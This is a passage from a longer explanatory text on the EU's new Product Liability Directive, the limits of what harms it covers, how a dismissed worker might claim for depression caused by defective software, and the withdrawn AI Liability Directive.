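The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help only in unusual cases. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. However, the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover lost wages or discrimination on their own. If the dismissal caused a medically recognised depression, the worker might be able to claim for that illness and the earnings she lost because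 of it, but she would first have to show that the software was defective under the directive's definition, which concerns safety. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in other claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.
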